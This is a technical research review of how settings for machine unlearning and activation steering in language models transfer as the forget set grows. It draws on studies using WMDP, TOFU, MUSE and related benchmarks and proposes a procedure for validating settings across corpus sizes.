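Noise changes the vector's length as well as its direction. In the same model, $v$ is longer than $\mu$ by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + r/n}$, which is 1.87 with 10 pairs and 1.12 with 100. The extra length is all noise, so adding pairs reduces the noise at a given $\alpha$ while the useful steering effect stays the same on average. A strength that produced incoherent text with 10 pairs might be fine with 100.

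Some developers first scale every vector to length 1 to make strengths comparable. The useful push then grows from 0.53$\alpha$ with 10 pairs to 0.89$\alpha$ with 100, so an $\alpha$ chosen with 10 pairs would push about two thirds harder with 100. With or without this scaling, it makes sense to choose $\alpha$ again after adding examples, until the vector stops changing much.

A steering vector may fail on some inputs even when adding examples no longer changes it. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of steering on individual questions for 40 behaviours and found that it had the opposite of the intended effect on some questions, and on almost half of them for several behaviours. More of the same data would probably not have helped much, although they suggested that their datasets might have been too small. They used about 400 examples per vector for most behaviours, on the same Llama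 model and layer as Braun, and by Braun's measurements most of those vectors should have been close to stable.

Both findings can hold because adding pairs makes the estimate of the average more precise but leaves the individual pairs as scattered as before. If $r$ is 25, for example, the difference from a single pair has a similarity of only about 0.2 with the average. Braun found that behaviours whose pairs agreed more in direction were easier to steer, had fewer questions that moved the wrong way, and needed fewer pairs for a stable vector. Low agreement between pairs is therefore a more useful warning sign than an unstable average.

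Suppose that each unit of steering strength moves 55% of questions by 1 in the intended direction and 45% by 0.5 in the wrong direction. The average effect is 0.325 per unit, so a strength of 2 gives an average shift of 0.65. Now suppose the target set grows and the proportions become 40% and 60%, while the vector stays the same. The average effect drops to 0.1 per unit. Reaching the same average shift would take a strength of 6.5, and the questions that move in the wrong direction would then move by 3.25 instead of 1.

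Some of the variation came from superficial features. Models were generally easier to steer towards "Yes" than "No". Some behaviours were easier to steer towards option A and others towards option B, with no clear overall trend. These biases appeared even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the data. Vectors also tended to work less well when the instructions around the question changed. These results all come from multiple-choice answers, where a shift in preference is easy to measure, so they provide little direct evidence of how strength transfers in longer text.

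There is also no single correct direction for a steering vector to converge on. Braun computed vectors from seven training prompt formats and found that they pointed in noticeably different directions but steered about equally well. A low similarity between an old vector and a new one is a reason to retest the behaviour, but it doesn't show that either vector is worse.

### Several vectors at once

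A larger target set may contain several behaviours, each with its own vector. Tan and colleagues mention combining vectors as a possibility but tested them one at a time, and the evidence considered here includes no experiment that raises the number of vectors and retunes their strengths. Geometry at least shows what to expect. If a developer adds $k$ vectors of length 1, each with strength $\alpha$, and every two have a similarity of $s$, the total change to the activation has length

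$$\alpha\sqrt{k + k(k-1)s}$$

Adding ten perpendicular steering vectors of equal length moves the activation 3.2 times as far as adding one. If each pair of vectors has a cosine similarity of 0.2, the ten move it 5.3 times as far, and the push along each vector is 2.8 times what the developer intended because the other nine contribute to it. A strength that was safe for one behaviour could easily produce incoherent text with ten.

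Averaging the ten vectors into one causes the opposite failure. If they are perpendicular, each behaviour gets a tenth of the original push, and even if every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.2, it gets only 28%. Lowering every strength as the list grows has the same drawback. It may be better to apply each vector only to relevant inputs, as GUARD-IT does with questions that resemble its forget set, because then few vectors act at the same time. The developer then has to tune the conditions for applying each vector instead.

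### Guardrails that held on a larger forget set

One gated method kept working on a much larger forget set without new settings. In *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable subject. The method, called dynamic sparse-autoencoder guardrails, finds features that are much more active on the forget set than on the retain set and keeps the 20 strongest.

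The method calculates the share of tokens in each text that activate at least one of these features. If the share is above a threshold, it sets all 20 features to a large negative value for the whole text, which blocks the subject. Otherwise it changes nothing. For MUSE's News articles, the threshold was the 90th percentile of the retain set, so about one in ten retained texts would trigger the intervention.

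On the standard News set, the score for knowledge of the forgotten articles fell from 29.5 to 0.4, while the score for retained knowledge fell only from 26.8 to 25.7. Word-for-word recall of the articles fell by less than half, from 21.2 to 11.8. Muhamed and colleagues then kept these settings and enlarged the forget set from 0.8 to 3.3 million tokens. The balance between forgetting and retention stayed good, but it got much worse for the methods that train the weights.

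This is unsurprising given the design, because a larger forget set adds no weight updates, the number of blocked features stays at 20, and the threshold comes from the retain set. More articles mainly improve the estimate of which features to block, but too few can make that estimate unreliable. On WMDP's biosecurity questions, results were steady with between 20% and 80% of the data, but with less than 20% the model answered more of the hazardous questions correctly.

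The test covered only a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, and the method requires a good sparse autoencoder for each model. Twenty features may have been enough for the larger forget set because it only added more BBC articles, so the subject hardly changed. Adding chemistry and malware to the news articles would be a harder test of the same settings.

ICCU sets its threshold from the forget examples, so most of them stay within it as targets accumulate, but false refusals gradually increase. The guardrails instead forget less reliably as targets accumulate, because their threshold is set from the retain set to keep the false-alarm rate fixed.

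Muhamed and colleagues removed four sets of news articles in sequence. The results stayed good whether they rescored all the features after each request or pooled the features chosen for each one. Pooling the features from four requests could bring the total to 80. More ordinary text would then activate at least one of them, so the threshold would have to rise to keep false alarms at one in ten. A text about only one of the removed subjects could then fall below the threshold.

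## What is known about real hazard corpora

The best public example of a hazard corpus is the text that accompanies WMDP. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page lists about 24,500 documents for biosecurity and 1,000 for cybersecurity. RMU usually uses 600 documents, about 2.4% of the biosecurity corpus. Pal and colleagues found that a few dozen work nearly as well on WMDP's own questions, so developers working toward the benchmark have little reason to use the rest.

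Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced RMU along with the benchmark questions in *The WMDP Benchmark*, and tried training it for 150, 300 or 500 updates. If each batch held four documents, 150 updates would cover 600 documents and 500 would cover 2,000. At that batch size, one pass over the whole biosecurity corpus would take about 6,100 updates, or about 12 times their longest run. Training length mattered, since on Yi, a 34-billion-parameter model, activations on hazardous text grew sharply only after about 200 updates.

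The other settings varied widely between models. The retain weight was 1,200 for the seven-billion-parameter Zephyr, 350 for Yi and 1,600 for Mixtral, and the random vector's scale was 6.5 for Zephyr and 300 for the other two. Li and colleagues give no rule for adjusting these settings to the amount of text. The instructions for their code, which the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces, tell users to choose settings "depending on your unlearning goals".

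No AI laboratory appears to have published unlearning settings that it tested at several sizes of a real hazard corpus. A developer who wanted to use all of WMDP's biosecurity documents, about 41 times RMU's usual sample, would have to find new settings without that guidance.

### Larger collections contain more mistakes

A laboratory could also search its own training data for hazardous documents, either to filter them out before training or to build a forget set afterwards. This search would cover far more text than WMDP's corpora contain. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) describe a family of open models trained on up to 500 billion tokens of web text. While preparing the data, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched their test material. These made up less than 0.002% of the total, so the collection must have held more than 377 million documents.

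At that scale, even an accurate filter makes many mistakes. If one document in 10,000 were hazardous, a filter that found 90% of these but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would return about 34,000 hazardous documents and 377,000 harmless ones from a total of 377 million. More than nine in ten flagged documents would be errors. These rates are invented for illustration, but the problem arises whenever hazardous documents are much rarer than harmless ones.

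The consequences depend on what the developer does with the flagged documents. Deleting 377,000 harmless documents before training removes a thousandth of the data. If the developer used them as a forget set, the model would be trained to forget whatever they contain, which could include a lot of ordinary chemistry or computer science.

Li and colleagues kept their corpora cleaner by choosing documents more narrowly. For biosecurity, they used the research papers on which they had based the test questions. For cybersecurity, they searched GitHub for phrases such as "firewall bypass", had Mixtral rate each passage from 0 to 10 for practical detail on hacking, and kept only those that scored at least 9. This strict threshold keeps out most harmless text but probably also excludes some hazardous text. In the biosecurity corpus, a paper that supports one dangerous question may still consist mostly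 of standard biology.

The questions also needed correcting. The developers removed some biosecurity questions a few weeks after publication because the questions had too little potential for misuse, according to the notes that Ecosyste.ms reproduces. Experts who revised their judgement on a set of a few thousand questions would probably do so more often on hundreds of thousands of documents.

### Overlap with legitimate science

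Even a correctly labelled hazard corpus shares much of its content with subjects a model should keep. The next table shows how accuracy on WMDP and parts of MMLU changed when Li and colleagues used RMU to remove biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge. Random guessing scores about 25%.

| Test | Zephyr, before / after | Yi, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biosecurity | 63.7% / 31.2% | 75.3% / 30.7% |
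| WMDP cybersecurity | 44.0% / 28.2% | 49.7% / 29.0% |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1% / 57.1% | 72.6% / 70.6% |
| MMLU college biology | 68.1% / 63.2% | 88.9% / 84.0% |
| MMLU virology | 52.4% / 25.9% | 57.2% / 22.3% |
| MMLU computer security | 65.0% / 45.0% | 84.0% / 46.0% |

Both models lost almost all the knowledge of introductory virology they had shown, while the overall score fell by no more than two points. A developer who tuned the retain weight on the overall score would not have noticed the loss.

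The retain set partly explains the damage. Li and colleagues built retain sets of ordinary biology and computer science text, but RMU worked better with general Wikipedia text, because closely related text tended to restore the knowledge RMU had just removed. General Wikipedia text, however, gives little indication of which biology to keep. Choosing a retain set becomes harder as a hazard corpus grows, because a forget set that covers more of biology leaves less that is safely outside it.

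Some subjects are also harder to separate from related subjects than others. Li and colleagues used RMU to remove three academic subjects from Zephyr, with textbooks as the forget sets. Removing economics lowered accuracy in econometrics from 45.6% to 41.2%, and removing physics lowered accuracy in mathematics from 34.6% to 29.2%. Removing law lowered accuracy in jurisprudence much more, from 71.3% to 37.0%. A retain weight that protects the subjects related to one forget set may therefore be too low for another forget set of the same length.

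### Widely known facts

A small, expert-written hazard set can contain mostly obscure details. A broad one will also include facts that appear in many textbooks and websites, and the same settings can affect those facts differently.

Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, tested this with small language models that they trained from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies. One sixth of the biographies appeared ten times as often as the others. They then used gradient ascent with a retain term to make each model forget answers to questions about either a group of the frequent people or an equally large group of the rare ones.

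In the smallest model, accuracy on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both frequently and rarely mentioned people. But when the model completed sentences from biographies, it still scored about 20 points higher on the frequently mentioned people. Question accuracy alone would not have shown this difference. The gap between answering questions and completing biographies was wider in larger models.

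Krishnan and colleagues found a similar pattern with real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. They counted how often pairs such as a country and its capital appeared close together in that data. In each of their three datasets, the common facts had a median count at least 100 times that of the rare ones. When each forget set contained 100 facts, the rare ones were easier to remove. The common ones either remained or only seemed to have been removed, depending on the test.

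*The Silence of the Facts* (Borisiuk, Savchenko et al., 2026) varied both the popularity of the targeted facts and the size of the forget set. Its benchmark, UNLamb, has 11,600 questions about real people, places and works, ranked by how often people view the relevant Wikipedia page. Borisiuk and colleagues fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama on all the answers, then removed either the least popular or the most popular 5%, 10% or 15% (about 580, 1,160 and 1,750 facts). Every run lasted two epochs with a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$. In each table cell, the first number is how much of the targeted answers the model still gave, and the second is the same measure for the retained answers. Before unlearning, all scores were at least 0.97.

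| Method and target | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, rare | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.87 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Gradient ascent, popular | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.19 / 0.41 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| GradDiff, rare | 0.92 / 0.99 | 0.85 / 0.98 | 0.45 / 0.73 |
| GradDiff, popular | 1.00 / 0.99 | 1.00 / 0.99 | 0.18 / 0.55 |
| NPO, rare | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.76 / 0.94 | 0.05 / 0.19 |
| NPO, popular | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.41 / 0.83 | 0.01 / 0.14 |
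| RMU, rare | 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.74 / 0.35 |
| RMU, popular | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.60 | 0.82 / 0.31 |

This repeats the pattern from TOFU with real facts. At 5%, most methods removed almost nothing. At 15%, gradient ascent left nothing, and NPO destroyed most of what the model should have kept. RMU did growing damage to the retained facts without removing many more of the targeted ones. MMLU accuracy was used to check for damage but hardly reflected it. After gradient ascent on the popular 10%, the model lost more than half of the retained facts, but its MMLU accuracy fell only from 67.0% to 65.9%.

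Borisiuk and colleagues conclude that popular facts need more aggressive settings. Their RMU results support this, as does GradDiff's failure to remove popular facts at 10%. But gradient ascent and NPO removed popular facts more thoroughly than rare ones at 10%, and did more damage in the process. Fine-tuning may have confounded the comparison. The model had scored 0.54 on the popular 15% and only 0.05 on the rare 15% before fine-tuning, so it learned most of the rare facts just before the experiment. In a similar test on Gemma 7B, gradient ascent cut the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85.

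Popularity therefore seems to change the right setting, but may not always make facts harder to remove. Borisiuk and colleagues also tried lower learning rates at 15%. With gradient ascent at $10^{-5}$, the score on popular facts fell to 0.50, while the score on retained facts was 0.84. When rare facts were the target, the same rate had little effect, and their score stayed at 0.94. At $2 \times 10^{-5}$, the scores on targeted and retained facts both fell below 0.04, whichever group was the target. A hazard corpus that mixes popular and rare facts may have no single learning rate that suits both.

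### Text planted during pretraining

TOFU adds its facts in a short round of fine-tuning after pretraining, whereas real models learn hazardous knowledge during pretraining. The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues, which have one or eight billion parameters, are closer to the real case. Wei and colleagues inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of some of these models, and randomly chose how often each text appeared, from zero to 256 times. They trained matching models on the same web text without the insertions, which gives researchers a reference for what successful removal would look like.

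The planted text totalled 79.9 million tokens, which was 0.08% of the 100-billion-token training corpus and 0.016% of the 500-billion-token one. Models trained on the larger corpus memorised it less well, even though they had seen it equally often. Models also tended to forget text that appeared only early in training. The number of hazardous documents is therefore a poor estimate of how much a model has to unlearn, because models can differ in how strongly they memorise the same documents.

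Hu and colleagues tried several unlearning methods on the biographies planted in eight-billion-parameter Hubble models. They measured how closely the model's continuation of a biography matched the original text.

| Model | Match with the original biographies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 1.000 | 0.501 |
| Trained without the biographies | 0.119 | 0.515 |
| GradDiff | 0.988 | 0.500 |
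| NPO with retain training | 0.964 | 0.503 |
| RMU | 0.850 | 0.509 |
| SimNPO with retain training | 0.835 | 0.499 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.394 | 0.503 |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 0.512 |

On Hubble, most of the established methods forgot far too little, with no sign of collapse. In the same set of experiments, GradDiff reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers on TOFU to zero. The two results use different measures, and better settings might have helped on Hubble, but a developer who tuned GradDiff on facts learned in fine-tuning could easily end up with settings that remove little of the knowledge learned in pretraining.

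The planted book passages were much less informative because there was little for any method to remove. The model matched them at 0.197 before unlearning, compared with 0.169 for a model that had never seen them. Before testing settings on a hazard corpus, a developer needs to know how much of it the model has learned.

### Choosing which documents to use

Unlearning benchmarks come with the forget set already chosen, but a developer who gets a request such as "stop reproducing this song" first has to find the documents from which the model learned the song, including quotations and near-copies. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026) introduces CleanSlate, a benchmark for this step that covers songs and books.

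Forget sets built by searching for documents with similar words or exact matching passages often only weakly suppressed the text the models were meant to forget. When the documents were chosen with knowledge of how the test would measure success, the models suppressed that text almost completely, but they also got worse on songs and books that nobody had asked them to forget. Some models lost general abilities too.

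Songs are easier to define as unlearning targets than hazards are, because anyone can check whether a model has reproduced a lyric. With dangerous knowledge, the developer must also decide which explanations, examples and background facts make a harmful answer possible. If the first forget set fails, adding documents or raising the learning rate might help, and CleanSlate's results are a reason to look at the documents first.

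### Why a hazard corpus keeps growing

A newly published paper doesn't necessarily give a developer more to unlearn, because a model whose training ended before the paper appeared has not learned from it. Adding the paper to the forget set could damage the model without removing any knowledge, since the model may assign low probability to the paper's details, and gradient ascent makes its largest updates on improbable text. New papers matter more for the next model, whose training data may include them.

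Developers may also decide to cover a new kind of threat. Li and colleagues wrote test questions on chemical weapons but did not try to remove that knowledge, because they doubted the benefits would outweigh the loss of general ability. Removing biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge left Zephyr's accuracy on the chemical questions unchanged at 45.8% and lowered Yi's only from 58.6% to 55.4%. A developer who later wanted to cover chemistry would need new documents and a new retain set, and would have little reason to expect the old settings to work.

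An evaluator may also find that the model still answers a dangerous question that the forget set did not cover. The developer then adds documents on that topic to the set. If this happens every few weeks, the model goes through a series of removals, and damage can accumulate.

A corpus can also shrink, as WMDP's question set did when its developers dropped questions they decided were not dangerous enough. Correcting a forget set after unlearning is harder than correcting a test, because the developer would have to retrain the model on the lost material or repeat the unlearning from the original weights.

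### Listing what to keep instead

One way to avoid an ever-growing list of hazards is to specify what the model should keep and remove everything else. Sasaki, Nakayama and colleagues (2026), in *Exclusive Unlearning*, did this for models meant only for medicine or only for mathematics. The model generates random text, which stands in for everything it knows, and training then makes its predictions on that text as uncertain as possible. The forget loss for generated text $x$ of $T$ tokens is

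$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}[\log p_\theta(x)] = \mathrm{KL}[p_\theta \,\|\, p_u] - T\log V$$

where $p_\theta$ is the model's distribution, $p_u$ gives every token the same probability, and $V$ is the size of the vocabulary. The last term is constant, so lowering the loss brings the model closer to random guessing. Ordinary training on medical or mathematical examples runs alongside and protects the chosen subject. If the model's predictions for a request are close to random, the system replaces its output with a fixed refusal.

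In the medical experiments, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) succeeded at most 0.3% of the time on all four models. Conventional unlearning with 40,000 harmful examples stopped almost all plain harmful requests but let through 21% to 42% of jailbreaks. In the mathematical experiments, conventional unlearning did just as well on two of the four models.

A seven-billion-parameter OLMo lost nearly all its ability outside the chosen subject, medicine. It kept most of its accuracy on medical questions (47.5%, down from 50.6%), but its score on school mathematics problems dropped from 71.3% to 0.4% and its MMLU accuracy fell to chance. This loss may be acceptable in a hospital's assistant, but not in a general-purpose one.

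Exclusive Unlearning still has a loss weight to tune. Its total loss is

$$L = \lambda L_{\text{forget}} + (1-\lambda)L_{\text{retain}}$$

so here a higher $\lambda$ means more forgetting. Sasaki and colleagues describe the method as robust to this choice, and for most models it was. The medical results for the two smallest models, with about one billion parameters each, show an exception. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded, first for plain harmful requests and then for jailbreak versions of the same requests.

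| Setting | Llama, plain / jailbreak | OLMo, plain / jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8.8% / 51.1% | 0.9% / 11.1% |
| $\lambda = 0.2$ | 11.5% / 2.7% | 5.5% / 1.6% |
| $\lambda = 0.6$ | 0.0% / 0.3% | 10.1% / 2.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.8$ | 0.0% / 0.2% | 12.0% / 2.2% |
| $\lambda = 0.95$ | not tried | 0.0% / 0.0% |

With a forget weight $\lambda$ of 0.8, OLMo answered far more plain harmful requests than before unlearning. Medical training alone raised that rate to 18.9%, so the retain term was probably weakening the model's earlier refusal training faster than the forget term could compensate. Only a forget weight of 0.95 solved the problem. That makes the ratio of retain weight to forget weight about 0.05, compared with 0.67 for the $\lambda$ of 0.6 that worked on Llama. OLMo did not have this problem when the retained subject was mathematics.

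When Sasaki and colleagues raised the number of generated text samples for Llama from 4,000 to 40,000 at a fixed weight of 0.6, the success rate of plain requests fell from 9.7% to zero, and stayed there at 80,000. They did not report whether the model kept its medical accuracy in these tests. Variety mattered at least as much as quantity. Even with 40,000 samples, 33–40% of jailbreaks succeeded when they limited the generated user prompts to 16 tokens instead of 64.

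The protection does not last if someone trains the model further, since fine-tuning on 400 ordinary examples brought the success rate of attacks back to about 40%. Exclusive Unlearning also can't separate dangerous from useful knowledge within the subject it keeps. Sasaki and colleagues found that the medical model still responded to many health and biology questions from general datasets, because it represents them much like medical ones. For the same reason, it might still answer hazardous questions about pathogens or drugs, so a developer of a medical model would still need a conventional forget set for them.

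## How to validate settings before a larger removal

Researchers have tested several techniques that make an intervention less dependent on the amount of targeted data, but they have not tested a complete procedure for transferring settings from a small target set to a much larger one. Any such procedure, including the size sweep below, is therefore still a proposal.

### Stopping once the model has forgotten enough

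With a fixed number of epochs, a larger forget set means more weight updates, whether or not they are needed. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) introduced a method called MASC that instead stops when forgetting reaches a chosen level.

At each position in a forget-set answer, MASC compares the original next token with the $k$ tokens that the model considers the likeliest alternatives. On TOFU, $k$ is 10. If $z_y$ is the model's raw score (logit) for the original token and $z_1, \dots, z_k$ are its scores for the alternatives, the margin is

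$$m = z_y - \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{z_j}$$

MASC counts a margin above about 0.85 as a violation. Above that margin, the original token would have a probability of more than 0.7 if the tokens being compared were the only options. Training pushes down only the tokens that are in violation or close to it, while a penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour on the retain set. MASC periodically checks 8 to 16 forget examples outside the current batch, and stops once the average share of tokens in violation is within a tolerance (47.5% on TOFU).

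That tolerance limits verbatim recall. If a 30-token answer meets it, at least 16 of the tokens have a probability of 0.7 or less, so the model reproduces the whole answer with a probability of at most $0.7^{16}$, or about 0.3%. However, the check averages over several answers, so some may still be above the tolerance when training stops. The bound also doesn't cover paraphrases.

On TOFU's 400-pair set, with a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2, MASC stopped after about 80 updates and 88 seconds, while the other methods ran for 305 to 983 seconds. It was faster partly because it trained only LoRA adapters, a small set of added weights. When all the weights were trained, MASC took 141 seconds. Utility didn't fall, but the answers the model was meant to forget still had an average probability of 0.33, compared with 0.15 for a retrained model. On MUSE News, the score for retained knowledge dropped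 to 23, while NPO with a retain penalty scored 44. A rule that stops training when the model has forgotten enough doesn't measure how much other knowledge the model has lost.

Di Gennaro and colleagues varied the size of the model but not the size of the forget set, so it is unknown how well the rule works on a larger one. They also chose the tolerance (47.5% for TOFU, 55% for News and 10% for Books) and the weight on the forget loss separately for each dataset. The rule works only with MASC's own loss. Under GradDiff and SimNPO, the share of tokens in violation hardly changed, so the rule would not have stopped those methods.

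A sample of 16 is also small for a varied corpus. If unlearning has failed on one topic that makes up 5% of the corpus, 16 random examples will miss that topic 44% of the time, and when they include it, the other examples will dilute its effect on the average score. A developer could instead check a few examples from every topic and stop unlearning only when every topic passes.

### Training under a limit on damage

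PDU and BLADE control the damage directly. Entesari, Hatami and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Entropic Unlearning*, designed PDU to minimise the forget loss while keeping the retain loss below a limit $\varepsilon$. The developer might set $\varepsilon$ at 10% above the original model's retain loss, for example. After a warm-up with a fixed retain weight $\lambda$, every update also adjusts the weight:

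$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta_\lambda (L_{\text{retain}} - \varepsilon)\bigr)$$

The retain weight rises while the retain loss is above the limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by $\eta_\lambda$. This should make settings easier to reuse at another size, because "at most 10% worse on the retain set" means the same thing for 400 examples as for 25,600, whereas a retain weight of 5 does not.

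BLADE uses a similar limit but raises the weight faster than it lowers it. It adds 0.1 times any excess over the limit and subtracts only 0.01 times any shortfall, so it takes ten updates with the loss 0.5 below the limit to undo one with the loss 0.5 above it. The weight does drift back down when the loss is below the limit, although Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call the increase permanent.

BLADE's forget loss also has a built-in end point. For each token, it is

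$$\max\bigl(0,\; \tau \log V - H(p)\bigr)$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H(p)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction, a measure of how unsure it is. With $\tau = 0.7$ and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the loss reaches zero when the model is as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among about 3,800 tokens. Beyond that point the token no longer contributes to the update. Such a high level of uncertainty probably also explains why BLADE sometimes answers forgotten questions with strings that aren't language.

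PDU's forget loss pushes the model's scores for all tokens towards equality. Entesari and colleagues call this loss bounded, while Toufikuzzaman and colleagues call it unbounded and blame it for damage to retained knowledge. Both can be right because the loss is convex, and a non-constant convex function of unrestricted scores can be bounded below but has no upper bound.

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues removed or replaced BLADE's parts one at a time on MUSE Books, with a single seed. The combined score fell from 0.823 to 0.233 without the limit on retain loss, to 0.459 when they trained all the weights instead of adapters, and to zero with a forget loss like PDU's. Leaving out the repair steps before each forgetting step made almost no difference (0.819). They ran these tests only at the standard size, so it isn't clear which part kept BLADE stable on the enlarged News set.

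PDU still collapsed at four times the standard News size. Its retain weight responds only after the retain loss has gone over the limit, and nothing in the rule shortens the training or lowers the learning rate. Both methods also have settings that a developer must still choose:

| Setting | TOFU | MUSE |
|---|---|---|
| PDU: limit on retain loss | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| PDU: speed of weight changes, $\eta_\lambda$ | 5 | 1 |
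| BLADE: limit, as a multiple of the retain loss early in training | 0.85 | 3.2 |
| BLADE: learning rate for forgetting | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| BLADE: maximum number of updates | 250 or 500 | 250 or 300 |

Toufikuzzaman and colleagues write that BLADE's limit needs no manual calibration across benchmarks, but they set the multiplier in the third row by hand. On TOFU the model has to do better on the retain set than it did early in training, while on MUSE its retain loss may more than triple. Someone with a new hazard corpus would not know which setting to copy. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues also note that nobody has tried BLADE on a whole domain, such as all unsafe biology.

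An average retain loss can also hide narrow damage. If the loss on 1% of the retain set rises from 1 to 6 and the rest stays at 1, the average rises by only 5%. A limit on the average could therefore miss damage like RMU's near-total removal of introductory virology. Separate limits for the subjects closest to the hazard would catch it.

Fixing the size of the edit in advance is cruder, but it doesn't depend on feedback during training. Abdul Muizz and colleagues chose settings on two of their three CIFAR datasets and applied them to the third. UnAct, which weakens a fixed percentage of units, was never more than 3.5 points from a retrained model, while SSD was up to 32 points away. In the worst case, the LFSSD cutoff chosen on the other two datasets left the model as far from the retrained one as it had been before the edit. A fixed percentage can still be too small, as it was for removing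 five classes at once.

### Choosing settings without a retrained model

Developers working on a real model have no retrained model to compare settings against. For image classifiers, Abdul Muizz and colleagues instead kept only the settings that reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, then chose the one with the highest accuracy on the other classes. Across three methods and three datasets, this picked the same settings as a comparison with retrained models in eight of nine cases. In the ninth, the result was 0.03 points worse.

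The rule works because we know in advance that a classifier retrained without a class will never predict that class. We have no such known value for language models, because even a retrained one gives the missing answers some probability, and on a real corpus nobody knows how much.

Dorna and colleagues tuned eight unlearning methods without a retrained model, using the harmonic mean of forgetting and utility. By that measure, GradDiff ranked first with 0.87 and SimNPO sixth with 0.49. When they added privacy scores, which require a retrained model, SimNPO ranked first with 0.53 and GradDiff last with 0.009, because GradDiff had forgotten far too much to resemble a model never trained on the data. Developers therefore need to decide whether forgetting too much matters, as it does for privacy requests, before they compare settings.

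They also recommend stress tests for a final audit, such as training the model on the forget set again or storing its weights at lower precision. Lowering the precision takes no skill or extra data, and it can undo a removal. On MUSE Books, Di Gennaro and colleagues found that SimNPO cut verbatim recall from 99.7 to zero, but recall rose back to 71 when they stored each weight in 4 bits. With the same change, recall rose from zero to 49 for NPO with a retain penalty and stayed at 0.9 for MASC.

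This matters especially for larger removals. Dorna and colleagues ran their precision test on models unlearned at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, because lower precision restores the most unlearned information when the learning rate was low. A developer who lowers the rate to keep a long removal from collapsing may end up with changes so small that rounding erases them. It would be sensible to run this test on the best settings at every size, not only in the final audit. Dorna and colleagues tuned only on the 400-pair set, and they don't mention the size of the removal in their advice on audits.

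### Checking whether the larger set is harder

If the extra material is harder to forget than the benchmark, settings can fail for reasons unrelated to size. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to measure this difficulty in advance. Their score uses *circuits*, the connections inside a model that matter most for a given prediction. They find one group of examples that unlearning removes easily and another that survives it, extract a reference circuit for each group, and compare the circuit of any other example with both:

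$$\text{difficulty} = \frac{1 - s_E}{(1 - s_E) + (1 - s_H)}$$

Here $s_E$ and $s_H$ are the example's similarities to the easy and hard circuits. A score near 0 means the example is easy to remove, and a score near 1 means it is hard to remove.

The test replaced TOFU's standard 400-pair forget set with sets chosen by this score and kept all settings the same. Averaged over four methods, forgetting fell from 57.8 to 43.7 points on the hard set and rose to 61.1 on the easy one. For NPO, forgetting fell from 54.0 to 35.7 on the hard set. Retained knowledge also suffered slightly more on the hard set. Settings tuned on a typical set can therefore produce far too little forgetting on a hard one, even when the amount of data is similar.

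Cheng and colleagues describe this score as a measurement taken before unlearning, but finding the two reference circuits requires repeated unlearning runs. They used sets of only 400 or 500 examples and didn't show that the score can predict which learning rate or retain weight to use. For now, it may be most useful for checking whether a small tuning set is about as hard to unlearn as the full corpus. Briefly running the tuned settings on a sample from each topic would take less compute and show which topics are hard to unlearn, but nobody seems to have compared the two checks.

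### A size sweep for a corpus 64 times the benchmark

Suppose a developer has tuned a method on 400 items and has to remove 25,600. The developer could tune it at 400, 1,600 and 6,400 items, see how the best setting changes, predict the best setting for 25,600, and test the prediction at a size not used in the fit.

The smaller sets should grow in the same way as the real one. If the corpus covers 64 topics with 400 items each, sets of 1, 4 and 16 whole topics imitate that growth. Random samples from all 64 topics would mostly test how well a few examples can substitute for many, as 30 documents did on WMDP. A single topic may be unusual, so the smallest size is worth repeating with several different topics. The retain set and the utility questions should stay the same throughout.

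It is also better to record every setting that passes than only the best one. In this invented example, the developer tries retain weights spaced a factor of 1.4 apart and takes the middle of the passing range as the best weight:

| Items to remove | Retain weights that pass | Best weight |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 to 8 | 2.8 |
| 1,600 | 2 to 8 | 4 |
| 6,400 | 4 to 8 | 5.7 |
| 25,600 (predicted) | only 8 | 8 |

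The best weight grows by a factor of 1.4 each time the set quadruples, which is a straight line on logarithmic axes:

$$\log \lambda^* = a + b \log n, \qquad b = 0.25$$

The range of passing weights is very narrow at 25,600 items, so a still larger corpus would probably need a different method. Someone who looked only at the best weight would conclude that 8 is enough.

The prediction is also less certain than it looks. If $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$ are the logarithms of the three best weights, the fitted line predicts

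$$y_4 = -\tfrac{2}{3}y_1 + \tfrac{1}{3}y_2 + \tfrac{4}{3}y_3$$

With this spacing, each best weight could be off by a factor of about 1.2. In the worst case those errors combine to a factor of 1.5, so the true best weight at 25,600 could be anywhere from 5.3 to 12, even if the straight line is exactly right.

The developer therefore tests an intermediate size first. At 12,800 items, the line predicts a weight of 6.7, which the developer runs with several seeds and without retuning. If the test fails, the trend was wrong and the prediction for 25,600 items can't be relied on. If it passes, the developer can go ahead with the full removal, but the resulting model still has to pass the same tests, because one doubling can change a lot, as when BLUR-NPO collapsed between 200 and 400 pairs.

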